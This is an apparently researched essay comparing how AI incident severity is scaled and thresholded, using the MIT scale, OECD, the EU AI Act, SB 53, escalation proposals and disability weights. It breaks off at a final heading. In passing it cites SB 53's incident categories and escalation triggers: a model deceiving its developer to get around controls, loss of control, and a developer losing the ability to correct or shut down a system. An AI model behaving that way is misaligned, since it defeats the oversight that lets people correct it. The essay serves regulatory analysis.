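The regulator from the opening example can use this table to place three of the four incidents quickly. The worker's crushed hand is level 2. The 40,000 medical records and the pension fund's $30 million are both level 3. The fake nude pictures of the teacher are harder to place, because the middle levels for harmful content refer to thousands of people and this incident has one victim. The pictures seem to fit better in the tracker's newer category of psychological harm.

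The regulator still doesn't know whether the leak was worse than the pension fund's loss, or whether either was really worse than the crushed hand. Mylius explicitly does not assert that levels are equivalent across categories and offers only a relative measure within each one, so the table holds ten separate ordinal scales that share level names.

### Dollars per death

Readers can use the numerical columns to check whether a level's lower limits could be equally bad in every category. If they were, dividing the level's dollar limit by its death limit would give the same figure at every level.

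| Boundary | Deaths | Financial loss | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Substantial | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Bottom of Severe | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Top of Severe | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Bottom of Catastrophic | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The first two rows imply the same value of a life, but that value then falls by a factor of 100 within the Severe level, because Severe covers a 10,000-fold range of deaths and only a 100-fold range of money. The last two rows have the same number of deaths but different amounts of money because the financial bands skip everything between $10 billion and $100 billion. A loss the size of BP's from the Macondo blowout therefore has no level. The property damage column has the same gap.

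These figures assume that "casualties" means deaths. Saeri and colleagues do not define the word, which in ordinary use often includes the wounded. Level 2 covers severe injuries with "no loss of life", which suggests that level 3 begins with the first death, and a footnote describes the upper limit of level 4 as a million deaths. Deaths therefore seem the likelier meaning. On that reading, however, a faulty AI system that permanently disabled 10,000 patients and killed none would cause only "minor" physical harm, on a par with a loss of $10,000 to $1 million. If casualties include the injured, the same event is a mass-casualty incident at level 4, and the $1 million in the first two rows is the amount equated with one casualty, so the amount for a death would be higher.

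The same check applies to privacy. Level 3 begins just above 1,000 people's data or one death, and level 4 begins just above 1 million people's data or 100 deaths. One death therefore corresponds to the data of 1,000 people at the first boundary and 10,000 people at the second.

The categories defined only in words are worse, because they put harms that few people would consider equally severe at the same level. Level 4 includes both an authoritarian takeover and a financial loss of $100 million, and under differential treatment it extends to "apartheid-like conditions". Level 2 includes both election interference and a loss of $10,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million at which level 5 begins.

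These boundaries are round numbers that help people sort incidents, and they work reasonably well within a category. Perhaps nobody meant them as exchange rates, but people do compare levels across categories. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the survey, reproduces the instruction that experts should use the highest level if several types of harm are possible. That rule only makes sense if a 4 in one category is worse than a 3 in another, which is far from obvious when the 4 is a loss of $100 million and the 3 is 99 deaths.

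Pairwise comparisons could test whether a severity level is equivalent across categories. Researchers could describe one incident at the bottom of level 4 in each category and ask people which incident in each pair is worse. If the levels were equivalent, the votes on every pair would split about evenly. A lopsided vote would show which category's boundary is misplaced, but the size of the correction would still depend on reference cases.

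### Thresholds for reporting

Most official definitions of a severe AI incident are thresholds. Officials applying them need to decide only whether an incident is bad enough to count, which requires less information than placing it on a five-level scale.

The OECD's framework comes closest to having severity levels. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights or other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Severity is one of seven mandatory fields in the 29-field framework, and its options are "hazard", "serious hazard", "incident", "serious incident", "disaster" and "other".

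The upper options are defined loosely, with no threshold in deaths or dollars between them. In the summary by Gomez and colleagues, an incident is typically limited in scope, while a disaster is large-scale, potentially irreversible and widely disruptive to society. The framework also has an optional field for economic losses, deaths, injuries and the number of people affected, which would be much more useful for calculating severity weights than these descriptions.

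The OECD counts near misses as hazards. Gomez and colleagues report that it merged the two because experts could not reliably tell near misses from other events without harm. The severity field therefore also describes whether harm happened. If its options form a ranking, a malfunction that almost killed a thousand people, which is a serious hazard, ranks below an incident in which someone sprained a wrist.

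The EU's AI Act has only one threshold for severity after the fact, the "serious incident". As Gomez and colleagues describe it, this covers:

- the death of a person or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death meets the definition, so an incident with one death falls in the same class as an incident with a thousand. For rights, the test is whether a breach of EU law has occurred, with no minimum amount of harm. This lets the law cover harms that have no natural unit, but somebody has to decide whether there was a breach, and Gomez and colleagues doubt that this is practical under time pressure. The deadlines vary a little with the kind of harm. Disruption of critical infrastructure must be reported within 48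 hours, while most other incidents allow longer.

The Act's reporting duty does not cover hazards. A voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models calls for developers to include some information about near misses, but only in their reports on serious incidents. Developers may therefore provide this information in an update every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, or in a final report up to 60 days after it is resolved.

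California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Dividing the two thresholds gives $20 million per person killed or seriously injured, which is 20 times the figure at the bottom of levels 3 and 4 on the MIT scale. The gap would be wider if the law counted only deaths. The legislature, like Mylius, may not have intended to set an exchange rate between lives and money.

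The large numbers apply only to some of the incidents that developers must report. According to Gomez and colleagues, SB 53 has four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

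Under SB 53, a single injury is enough to make an incident involving stolen weights or loss of control reportable. For other harms, the cause matters as well as the severity. If a hospital's AI system gave 60 patients a fatal dose through an ordinary error, the deaths would exceed the law's numerical threshold but might still not be reportable, because catastrophic risks must arise in specified ways, such as a model helping with biological weapons or evading control. The law sets no threshold for violations of rights or privacy. It also imposes no general duty to report near misses, although it does cover deception of the developer even when no harm results.

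California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026). A shorter deadline makes reports more useful for containing an incident, but developers must judge severity with less information.

### An escalation rule built on the MIT scale

The proposal by Gomez and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to base decisions on severity levels. It is a flowchart with eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, leading to escalation, an alert or no action. Under the severity criterion, an incident is escalated if harm in any single category reaches level 4 or 5 on the MIT scale.

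Gomez and colleagues describe this as a middle course between the EU's undefined "serious" and California's high thresholds. Under the thresholds that Saeri and colleagues print, this is true for money, since level 4 begins at $100 million and SB 53's figure is $1 billion. It is not true for deaths, since level 4 begins at 100 deaths and SB 53 uses 50 deaths or serious injuries. The proposal's short level descriptions could also mislead a hurried reader, because they mention death only at level 5, while the printed table places one death at level 3 and begins level 5 at a million deaths.

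The rule depends heavily on levels being equivalent across categories, because the same level triggers the same response in every category. It also ignores combinations of harms. An incident that causes 90 deaths, costs $90 million and exposes the data of 900,000 people is level 3 in all three categories, so it does not escalate on severity. An incident that costs $100 million and physically harms nobody does escalate. Severity weights would avoid this problem, because the regulator could add the weights for the different harms in the first incident.

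Some incidents below level 4 escalate for other reasons. One question is whether confirmed harm has occurred in two or more jurisdictions, and a yes leads directly to escalation. Read literally, this rule would send a minor privacy breach with one victim in France and one in Spain to the international level. Since many AI products have users in dozens of countries, the severity threshold might decide relatively few cases.

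Severity ratings also depend on how people count incidents. A widely used chatbot may cause thousands of nearly identical harms, which a database can record as one serious incident or as thousands of minor ones. Gomez and colleagues therefore combine incidents with a common root cause. Incidents that share technical components, such as the same model, count together if they occur within about 30 days. The window is about 60 days for similar patterns of use and about 90 days for similar behaviour across different models. The severity level then applies to the combined harm. If 150 people die in 150 separate incidents, each incident is level 3, but the cluster is level 4. If severity weights were additive, the total would be the same however the database divided the deaths.

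The proposal also contains something closer to a ratio scale, although it concerns how much of a harm is permanent. For each incident, an assessor estimates D, the fraction of the change from the original state that nobody can reverse, from 0 for full recovery to 1 for none. D enters a formula for overall impairment:

I = (C × N × D) + C_r

C is the baseline cost for each affected person or organisation, N is the number affected, and C_r is the cost of reaching a new normal state. Gomez and colleagues compare D to a disability weight, but the resemblance is mostly formal, since nobody has estimated D from comparisons with known cases. In the early stages, the assessor uses a worst-case guess. The formula also assumes that C is already known. In the patient records leak, N is 40,000 and D is probably close to 1, because nobody can make leaked records secret again, but the regulator would still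 need another source for C, the cost per patient.

### Near misses and the nuclear scale

Existing schemes disagree most about events in which nobody came to harm. CSET's first scale gave them full credit, so an incident that almost killed several people was as "severe" as one that did. Hoffmann and Frase instead put near misses in a class of their own, for cases with an imminent potential for harm. Under the escalation proposal, most near misses lead at most to an alert to other developers or countries. Three situations escalate before any harm has occurred:

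- a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment
- a developer can no longer confirm that it is able to correct or shut down a system

These triggers are reasonable for deciding when to act, because by the time harm is confirmed it could be too late to prevent it. They are less suitable for measuring severity. A stolen model that nobody uses may cause no harm, and the reason to respond to the theft is the probability and size of the harm that might follow.

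The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) combines actual harm and weakened safeguards more systematically. It has seven levels, from "anomaly" to "major accident", and the International Atomic Energy Agency intends each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Assessors look at the effects on people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radiation inside a facility, and defence in depth, the layers of safety measures that prevent accidents. An event can therefore be rated above zero even if no radiation escapes and nobody is hurt.

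The level of a near miss depends on how many safety measures were left and how bad the accident could have been, and it cannot exceed 3. A near-accident at a power plant with no safety provisions remaining is level 3, the same as an event that gives somebody radiation burns. The cap keeps near misses below real disasters, and the grading distinguishes a single faulty backup from the loss of every backup.

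INES can mix harm and potential harm because its main purpose is to inform the public. Gomez and colleagues point out that a country's duty to notify others of a nuclear accident depends on whether radiation could cross a border, not on the INES level. If a regulator used such a mixed scale to add up the harm from a year of AI incidents, a run of near misses could outweigh injuries that actually happened. The regulator could instead rate weakened safeguards separately and grade them as INES does. The triggers in SB 53 and the escalation proposal are all yes-or-no, so a model that evades one of five independent controls counts the same as one that evades the last remaining control.

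## Studies that turned AI severity levels into numbers

Four recent studies do arithmetic with the severity levels they assign to AI harms. The results depend on how far apart the levels are, which none of the studies measured. One spaces the levels equally, one uses weights that grow faster than equal spacing would give, and two set out to use only the order of the levels.

### How much the spacing matters

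If each incident has a single level, the spacing between levels does not affect the ranking, because any weights that rise with severity put a level 4 incident above a level 3 incident. The spacing matters when somebody adds levels, for example because one incident caused several kinds of harm.

Suppose the regulator rates four new incidents on the five-level scale that Saeri and colleagues published, then adds up the weights for every kind of harm reported in each incident. The table shows the totals when the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and when they have weights of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

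| Incident | Levels | Equal steps | Tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing software kills 150 patients | Physical 4 | 4 | 1,000 |
| A chatbot leaks 40,000 medical records, the hospital pays $2 million, and insurers use the data to turn people away | Privacy 3, financial 3, differential treatment 2 | 8 | 210 |
| A trading program loses $30 million | Financial 3 | 3 | 100 |
| A warehouse robot breaks a worker's leg, wrecks $200,000 of stock and delays orders at a cost of $500,000 | Physical 2, property 2, financial 2 | 6 | 30 |

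If the severity levels are equally spaced, the 150 deaths rank third, behind a broken leg and ruined stock. If each level counts ten times as much as the one below it, the deaths rank first and the warehouse accident drops from second to last.

Few people would defend the first ranking, but the multiplier of ten is arbitrary. The order in the last column stays the same for any multiplier above 3, so the regulator can rank these four incidents with only a rough idea of the spacing. How much worse one incident is than another depends much more on the multiplier. If each level is 4 times as bad as the one below, the dosing error is 1.8 times as bad as the leak. If each level is 100 times as bad, the dosing error is about 50 times as bad. The scale's limits for financial loss rise at least 100-fold at each step from level 2 upwards, so even tenfold steps may be too small.

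### Equal steps in a survey of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Saeri and colleagues used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November, and 214 experts completed all three rounds. They rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

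For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among the five severity levels according to how likely each level of harm was over the next five years. MIT's *Severity & Concern*, a web page presenting the results, describes the summary score as a weighted mean on a scale from 1 to 5. If an expert gave 10 points each to levels 1 and 2, 30 each to levels 3 and 4, and 20 to level 5, the mean would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5, or 3.4. This calculation makes the step from "negligible" to "minor" as large as the step from "severe" to "catastrophic".

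Five risks came out on top, assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The published mean for dangerous capabilities is only 1.4% higher than for false information, but the chance of catastrophe is about 1.7 times as high. With tenfold weights, dangerous capabilities would have between 1.2 and 1.8 times the expected harm of false information, depending on how the experts spread their other points. The 95% confidence intervals for the two catastrophe probabilities overlap slightly, so the real gap between them could be smaller.

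The spacing also affects how useful safety measures look. The experts rated every risk again, assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce it. Mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, a drop of at most 15% for dangerous capabilities. But the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%, a drop of over 40%. With tenfold weights, catastrophes account for most of the expected harm, so the same measures would look far more valuable.

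Saeri and colleagues base their main findings on the chance of catastrophe, which they found was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. This avoids the problem of spacing because it needs only the boundary of the top level, but it makes the findings depend heavily on where that boundary is. They warn that small changes to the descriptions of the levels could move individual risks across the 10% line. After a pilot with six experts, they raised the threshold for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because estimates already put the yearly damage from some risks above $10 billion.

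Besides doubting that levels are equivalent across harm categories, they warn that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, or imagined different ways of reaching the same level. One expert doubted that the cost of discrimination could stay below $20 billion a year. A $20 billion loss falls in the gap between the scale's "severe" and "catastrophic" levels, but five years of such losses total $100 billion, where "catastrophic" begins. Another expert asked whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. This expert's example was a statistical estimate of kidney function that makes some patients seem healthier than they are, so they miss out on transplants. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover.

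Saeri and colleagues think that agreeing on the level descriptions would take a separate Delphi study. That could make the levels comparable across categories, but expert agreement that two harms both belong at level 4 doesn't show how much worse level 4 is than level 3.

### A harm with no place on the scale

One of the 24 risks was "AI welfare", the possibility that people mistreat AI systems that can suffer or have other morally important interests. None of the scale's ten harm categories covers harm to an AI system. Experts were told to use the column for human and civil rights "and adjust for AI systems where appropriate", which they found difficult.

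The experts' comments suggest they were rating different things. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that no harm would occur, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, the suffering might be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming so far. Another thought current systems very probably had no welfare to harm, and expected harm to come from people making bad decisions because they believed otherwise. Saeri and colleagues left the ratings for this risk out of their main charts and caution that the low scores do not mean experts consider it unimportant.

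The first expert's view would barely change the scores even if the scale had a suitable column. Moving a one-in-a-million chance from level 1 to level 5 raises the mean by 0.000004. If each level weighs ten times the one below, it raises the expected weight by only 0.01. To represent a harm that is very unlikely but vastly worse than a million deaths, designers would have to give it its own weight, far above that for "catastrophic", and it is hard to see what they could calibrate that weight against.

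### Road-injury weights for autonomous vehicles

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) use methods from disease surveillance to judge whether a type of AI incident is rare, spreading or established. One of their case studies covers 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated July 2014 to February 2025. In an appendix, they check whether the trend changes when they give more weight to worse incidents.

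Their weights are loosely modelled on KABCO, a scale for road crashes named after its five grades: K for a death, A for an incapacitating injury, B for a lesser injury, C for a possible injury and O for property damage only. The weights rest on the assumption that worse incidents deserve proportionally more attention.

| Level | Weight | Incidents | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 18% |
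| Minor | 3 | 39 | 65% |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 17% |
| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Since 96% of the incidents are in the two lowest levels, the result depends heavily on how much the three highest levels count. They make up 17% of the total weight here, but would make up 7.5% with equal steps and 41% with tenfold steps.

The severity-weighted series rises over time, but chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 8% of the time (p = 0.078), which misses the usual 5% threshold. The plain count of incidents shows no significant trend (p = 0.775), and Abraham and colleagues suggest that incidents may be becoming more serious but not more frequent. The evidence for this contrast is thin, since a different regression in the same appendix finds that the number of incidents did rise (p = 0.007).

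The levels are a bigger problem than the weights. They come from a field in the database that records analysts' views of an incident's overall impact on national security. Two well-known fatal crashes, one involving a Tesla on Autopilot in May 2016 and the other an Uber test car in March 2018, are coded as neither "severe" nor "substantial". The three incidents coded as "substantial" are a navigation incident involving the app Waze during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. Each fatal crash therefore has a weight of at most 3, while the allegations against Tesla have a weight of 10.

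If the two fatal crashes each had a weight of 50, they would make up over a third of the total. Both happened in the first half of the period, and a rough calculation from the published slope suggests that the upward trend would become a slight decline.

Abraham and colleagues recognise that the field is a poor proxy for physical harm and recommend that future reports use an established injury scale. Reference cases would also help. If one had been a fatal crash with a weight of 50, the analysts would have noticed at once that such crashes were weighted 1 or 3 in their data.

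### A score built from ranks

One response to these problems is to avoid weights altogether. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Harmonics* that annotators may readily agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, but would disagree about how much worse. This is plausible, and it fits the workshops on the risk of arrest, where people ordered the scenarios consistently but gave them arbitrary numbers. However, Vei and colleagues assume this without testing it.

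Vei and colleagues use 816 expert annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC repository, another public collection. Each annotation records a kind of harm and a group that suffered it. The severity ranking applies only to the groups, so a worker's bruise and a worker's death count the same. Artists and content creators are ranked 1, workers 5, vulnerable groups 7, government 8 and the general public 9. They offer this ranking as an illustration, and users can substitute their own.

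The score for a category of harm is the area under a curve that passes through the groups from the lowest rank to the highest. For each group, the curve moves right by that group's share of the annotations and up by one equal step. Suppose there are three groups, with 20%, 30% and 50% of the annotations. The curve climbs from 0 to 1/3 over the first 20% of the width, to 2/3 over the next 30%, and to 1 over the last 50%. The area is 0.2 × 1/6 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 5/6, or 0.6. A category scores higher when more of its harm falls on high-ranked groups.

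The equal steps bring back the assumption that the method was meant to avoid. With a little algebra, the score reduces to:

score = (average rank − ½) / number of groups

In the example, the average rank is 2.3, and (2.3 − 0.5) / 3 is again 0.6. A category whose harms all fall on the group ranked 5 therefore gets the same score as one whose harms are split evenly between the groups ranked 1 and 9. Vei and colleagues are right that changing the general public's number from 9 to 10 would not affect the results, but this is because the formula uses the ranks 1 to 9 whatever numbers people supply. Splitting one group into two would change the distances between the others.

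Political and economic harm scores highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm lowest, at 0.51. Small changes to the ranking of groups barely affect the order of the harm categories. After up to five random swaps of neighbouring groups, that order still had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the original. But when Vei and colleagues allowed any ranking of the groups, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. Its score of 0.85 is close to the maximum because much of this harm falls on government and the general public, the two groups at the top of the illustrative ranking.

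The score can show which kinds of harm fall mostly on the groups that somebody has ranked highest, but not whether one incident was worse than another. Because it uses only shares of annotations, it would stay the same if every kind of incident became twice as common.

### A measure that ignores the order

In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analyse 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. In each of ten harm categories, an incident has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. They treat these ratings as ordinal and want a measure that combines all three.

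They start from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show inequality. The curve plots the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20% and so on. If everyone earns the same, the curve is a straight diagonal line. The Gini index measures how far the curve falls below that line.

A Lorenz zonoid does the same for several quantities at once, such as income and land. For every subset of people, it plots the subset's share of the population against its share of each quantity. The zonoid is the smallest shape without dents that contains all these points. Giudici and colleagues give an example with five observations, which have 32 subsets. The two largest make up 40% of the observations but hold 63% of the first quantity and 59% of the second. If all the observations were equal, any two would hold 40% of both quantities, and the shape would shrink to a line. A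 fatter shape means more inequality, which multidimensional Gini indices express as a single number.

When Giudici and colleagues apply this to AI harms, the five severity levels take the place of people, and the number of incidents at each level takes the place of income. The index is therefore high when most incidents are at one level, whichever level that is, and low when they are spread out. Shuffling the labels, which run from "negligible" to "catastrophic", would not change the index, so it ignores the order of the ratings even though the study describes them as ordinal.

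The paper also reports Vei and colleagues' score for each category, which can be converted back into an average rating. For five of the ten categories, the table compares the average rating for direct harm with one of the new indices.

| Harm category | Average direct rating (0 to 5) | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 1.65 | 0.359 |
| Financial | 1.34 | 0.391 |
| Physical | 1.14 | 0.438 |
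| Infrastructure | 1.01 | 0.459 |
| Environmental | 1.00 | 0.461 |

The two columns rank the categories in opposite orders. Environmental harm has the highest index because nearly all its ratings are at level 1, which on the tracker includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind. If all 1,498 incidents had the same rating, the index would be 0.462, barely above the figure for environmental harm, whether they were all at level 1 or all environmental catastrophes.

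Giudici and colleagues caution that a high index does not by itself mean that harms are more severe, more common or more important to society. They still suggest that the categories with the highest values may deserve closer examination when people set priorities for reducing harm. That seems like poor advice when the incidents in the top category have caused almost no reported harm.

The index is more useful for checking whether a severity scale distinguishes between incidents. The tracker's five levels barely do this for infrastructure and environmental harm, because almost all incidents are at the lowest level. Pairwise comparisons might separate these incidents, but only if they caused some harm of that kind.

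## Disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease study

None of those four studies measured how much worse one level of harm is than the next. Health researchers have worked on that problem since the 1990s to compare diseases that kill with diseases that disable. Their largest effort is the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. The World Bank commissioned the first version for a 1993 report, and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington has led the project since its 2010 version. That version introduced the current method, in which members of the public compare pairs of conditions and a second kind of question anchors the results.

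### Years of illness and years of life

The study counts lost health in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. Mathers and Stevens (2013), in *WHO methods and data sources for global burden of disease estimates 2000-2011*, a technical report from the World Health Organization (WHO), give the arithmetic:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

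Years of life lost = deaths × remaining life expectancy

Years lived with disability = new cases × disability weight × average duration

Disability weights allow the study to add years lived in ill health to years lost to early death. A weight of 1 means a state as bad as death, so ten years in a state weighted 0.1 count the same as one year lost to early death.

Suppose the warehouse robot leaves a 40-year-old worker with a crush injury, which has a disability weight of 0.132 in the 2013 revision. In the 2010 study's life table, a person of that age has about 44 years left to live. If the injury lasts for life, the worker loses 0.132 × 44, or 5.8 DALYs. If it heals after two years, the loss is 0.26 DALYs. Death would amount to 44 DALYs, about 8 times as much as the lifelong injury and 170 times as much as the temporary one. A regulator who wants a severity weight for the incident therefore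 needs to know both the injury's disability weight and how long it lasts.

One person can have several conditions at once, and adding their weights could produce a total above 1. Since 2010 the study has combined two weights with the formula 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂), so weights of 0.4 and 0.3 give 0.58 instead of 0.7. The designers of an AI severity scale would need a similar rule for an incident that harms the same person in several ways.

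The number of DALYs assigned to a death also depends on value judgments. The 1990s version discounted future years by 3% a year and gave less weight to years lived in childhood and old age, so a newborn's death counted as 33 DALYs. The 2010 study dropped both adjustments and adopted a longer reference life expectancy, which raised the figure to 86. WHO uses 92 because it measures lost years against the longest national life expectancy projected for 2050.

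### Ten experts in 1996

According to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, a panel of public health experts assigned the first disability weights to six classes of disability defined by limits on daily activities. For the 1996 version, ten health professionals valued 483 consequences of disease and injury. Kaufman (2014), in the blog post *Disability Weights*, explains that the panel met in Geneva and first agreed on weights for 22 "indicator" conditions. It then used these as reference cases, weighting the several hundred other conditions by comparison with them.

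Panel members set the weights for the indicator conditions through person trade-offs. In one form of the question, they decide how many people with a condition would have to live an extra year to match the value of an extra year for 1,000 healthy people. If the answer is N, a year with the condition is worth 1,000/N of a healthy year, and the disability weight is 1 − 1,000/N. The study's old weight of 0.6 for blindness corresponds to an answer of 2,500.

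This question asks people to agree that extending a blind person's life is worth less than extending a sighted person's. Several commentators called it unethical, and Mathers and Stevens report that participants in a later European project rejected it for the same reason.

The choice of judges was just as controversial. Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) set out the case for each group in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*. Health professionals know many different conditions, but when they judge one, they may unwittingly include the illnesses that usually accompany it. Patients know their own condition best, but they know less about others, and some adapt to a chronic illness and may understate what they have lost. The argument for asking the public is that weights used in public policy should reflect the public's views.

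There is some evidence that the choice of judges matters. In a study in Zimbabwe, health professionals' rankings of the 22 indicator conditions had a correlation of 0.91 with the Geneva panel's, but only about 0.3 with lay people's. In Burkina Faso, medical experts gave significantly lower weights than lay people to five of nine conditions. *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) found that the weight for paraplegia ranged from 0.047 to 0.725 across the studies reviewed, though those studies also differed in their questions and descriptions. Kaufman notes that nine other groups of experts produced average weights that correlated well with Geneva's. This shows that the Geneva panel was not unusual for a group of experts, but it does not address the critics' complaint that all the judges were experts.

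Charalampous, Polinder and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic literature review of disability weights measurement studies*, found that the share of disability weight studies using a panel from the general population rose from 14% in 2004–2011 to 32% in 2012–2021.

### Who is healthier?

For the 2010 version, Salomon and colleagues simplified the task so that people with no schooling could do it. They described two people with different health problems and asked which was healthier. They surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, mostly face to face at home, and another 16,328 through an open website. The website's respondents were far from typical, since 93% had higher education.

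The researchers worked with expert groups to write short descriptions of 220 health states in everyday language. The 1996 panel had seen labels such as "dislocation of shoulder", while the new respondents read that a person's shoulder was out of joint, painful and hard to move, and that the person had difficulty dressing and cooking. Most descriptions did not name the disease, so that respondents would judge its effects.

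Each person in the household surveys compared 15 random pairs from a pool of 108 health states. All were presented as lasting for life, so that people would not confuse how bad a condition is with how long it lasts. States that are usually temporary appeared only on the website, where some questions compared two temporary conditions. Many states appeared in both kinds of question, so the researchers could place all the states on one scale.

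The researchers then analysed 379,492 answers with probit regression, which here amounts to Thurstone's model. It gives each state a latent score, higher for worse health, and again the scores have no natural zero or unit. Death was not among the 220 states, and it probably could not have been, since nearly everyone would call a living person healthier than a dead one.

### Trading deaths against lifelong conditions

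To anchor the scores, Salomon and colleagues added population health equivalence questions to one version of the web survey. Respondents say which of two health programmes does more for the population's health. One prevents 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly, and the other prevents a larger number from getting a condition that lasts for life but does not kill.

Suppose the second programme prevents 5,000 cases. Someone who prefers to prevent the deaths must think that each case is less than a fifth as bad as a death, which puts the disability weight below 0.2. Someone who prefers to prevent the 5,000 cases puts it above 0.2. If N is the number of cases at which the two programmes seem equally good, then:

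w = 1,000 / N

Each answer gives only an upper or lower limit for the weight, so the researchers estimated the weights of 30 conditions with a form of regression designed for such data. These conditions are calibrated reference cases because their weights come from a separate measurement.

As Kaufman points out, this is still a person trade-off, although respondents are no longer asked to value the lives of disabled people less. The 2010 method still relied on this hard question, but only for 30 conditions. Kaufman counts about 4,000 respondents, all of them visitors to the website.

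The last step is to fit a line between the latent scores and the weights of the reference cases. Salomon and colleagues did not use the weights directly. They first converted each weight to its logit, ln(w / (1 − w)), which stretches the range between 0 and 1 to run from minus infinity to plus infinity. With s for the latent score, the line and its inverse are:

s = a + b × ln(w / (1 − w))

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − a)/b))

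The second formula turns any latent score into a weight between 0 and 1. For mild conditions, each step up the scale multiplies the weight by nearly the same factor, much as on the logarithmic line in the example of incidents A, B and C. The curve flattens near 1, so no condition can be rated worse than death.

### A crush injury, from votes to weight

The published weight for a crush injury in 2010 was 0.145. The votes and reference cases below are invented to show how the method could produce that number.

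Suppose the reference cases are a mild condition and a severe one. In the pairwise comparisons, 69% of people judge the crush injury less healthy than the mild condition, and 82% judge the severe condition less healthy than the crush injury. These percentages correspond to probit distances of 0.5 and 0.9, so with the mild condition set at 0, the latent scores are 0.5 for the crush injury and 1.4 for the severe condition.

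In the equivalence questions, people are evenly divided between preventing 1,000 deaths and preventing 20,000 cases of the mild condition, and between preventing 1,000 deaths and preventing 2,000 cases of the severe one. The weights of the two reference cases are therefore 0.05 and 0.5, and their logits are −2.94 and 0. The line through the two cases has a = 1.4 and b = 0.475. The logit for the crush injury is (0.5 − 1.4) / 0.475 = −1.89, which converts to a weight of 0.13.

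The study then adjusts for differences between surveys. It draws many random values of the logit, with a spread that reflects how much the survey results vary, converts them into weights, and averages the weights. If the standard deviation is 0.6, the average is 0.145. This is higher than 0.13 because the curve is steeper above that point than below it, so high draws raise the average more than low draws reduce it. Disagreement between surveys therefore raises the weights of mild conditions, even when the central estimate stays the same.

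The crush injury's weight depends heavily on the anchoring, even when the votes about the injury stay the same. Before the final adjustment, a straight line between the two reference weights would have given 0.21 instead of 0.13. If the equivalence answers had put the mild condition at 0.10 instead of 0.05, the logit method would have given 0.20.

Salomon and colleagues justify the logit with earlier evidence about how disability weights are distributed. The health economist Erik Nord (2013), in *Disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease 2010*, objects that nobody had validated the step from pairwise choices to weights with meaningful ratios, or explained it well enough for readers to judge whether the results were plausible. The 30 reference cases make a test possible, because a line with only two free numbers cannot pass through 30 arbitrary points. A good fit would show that the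 two kinds of answer are consistent, but not that people who trade 1,000 deaths for 20,000 cases mean the ratio literally.

### How much the countries agreed

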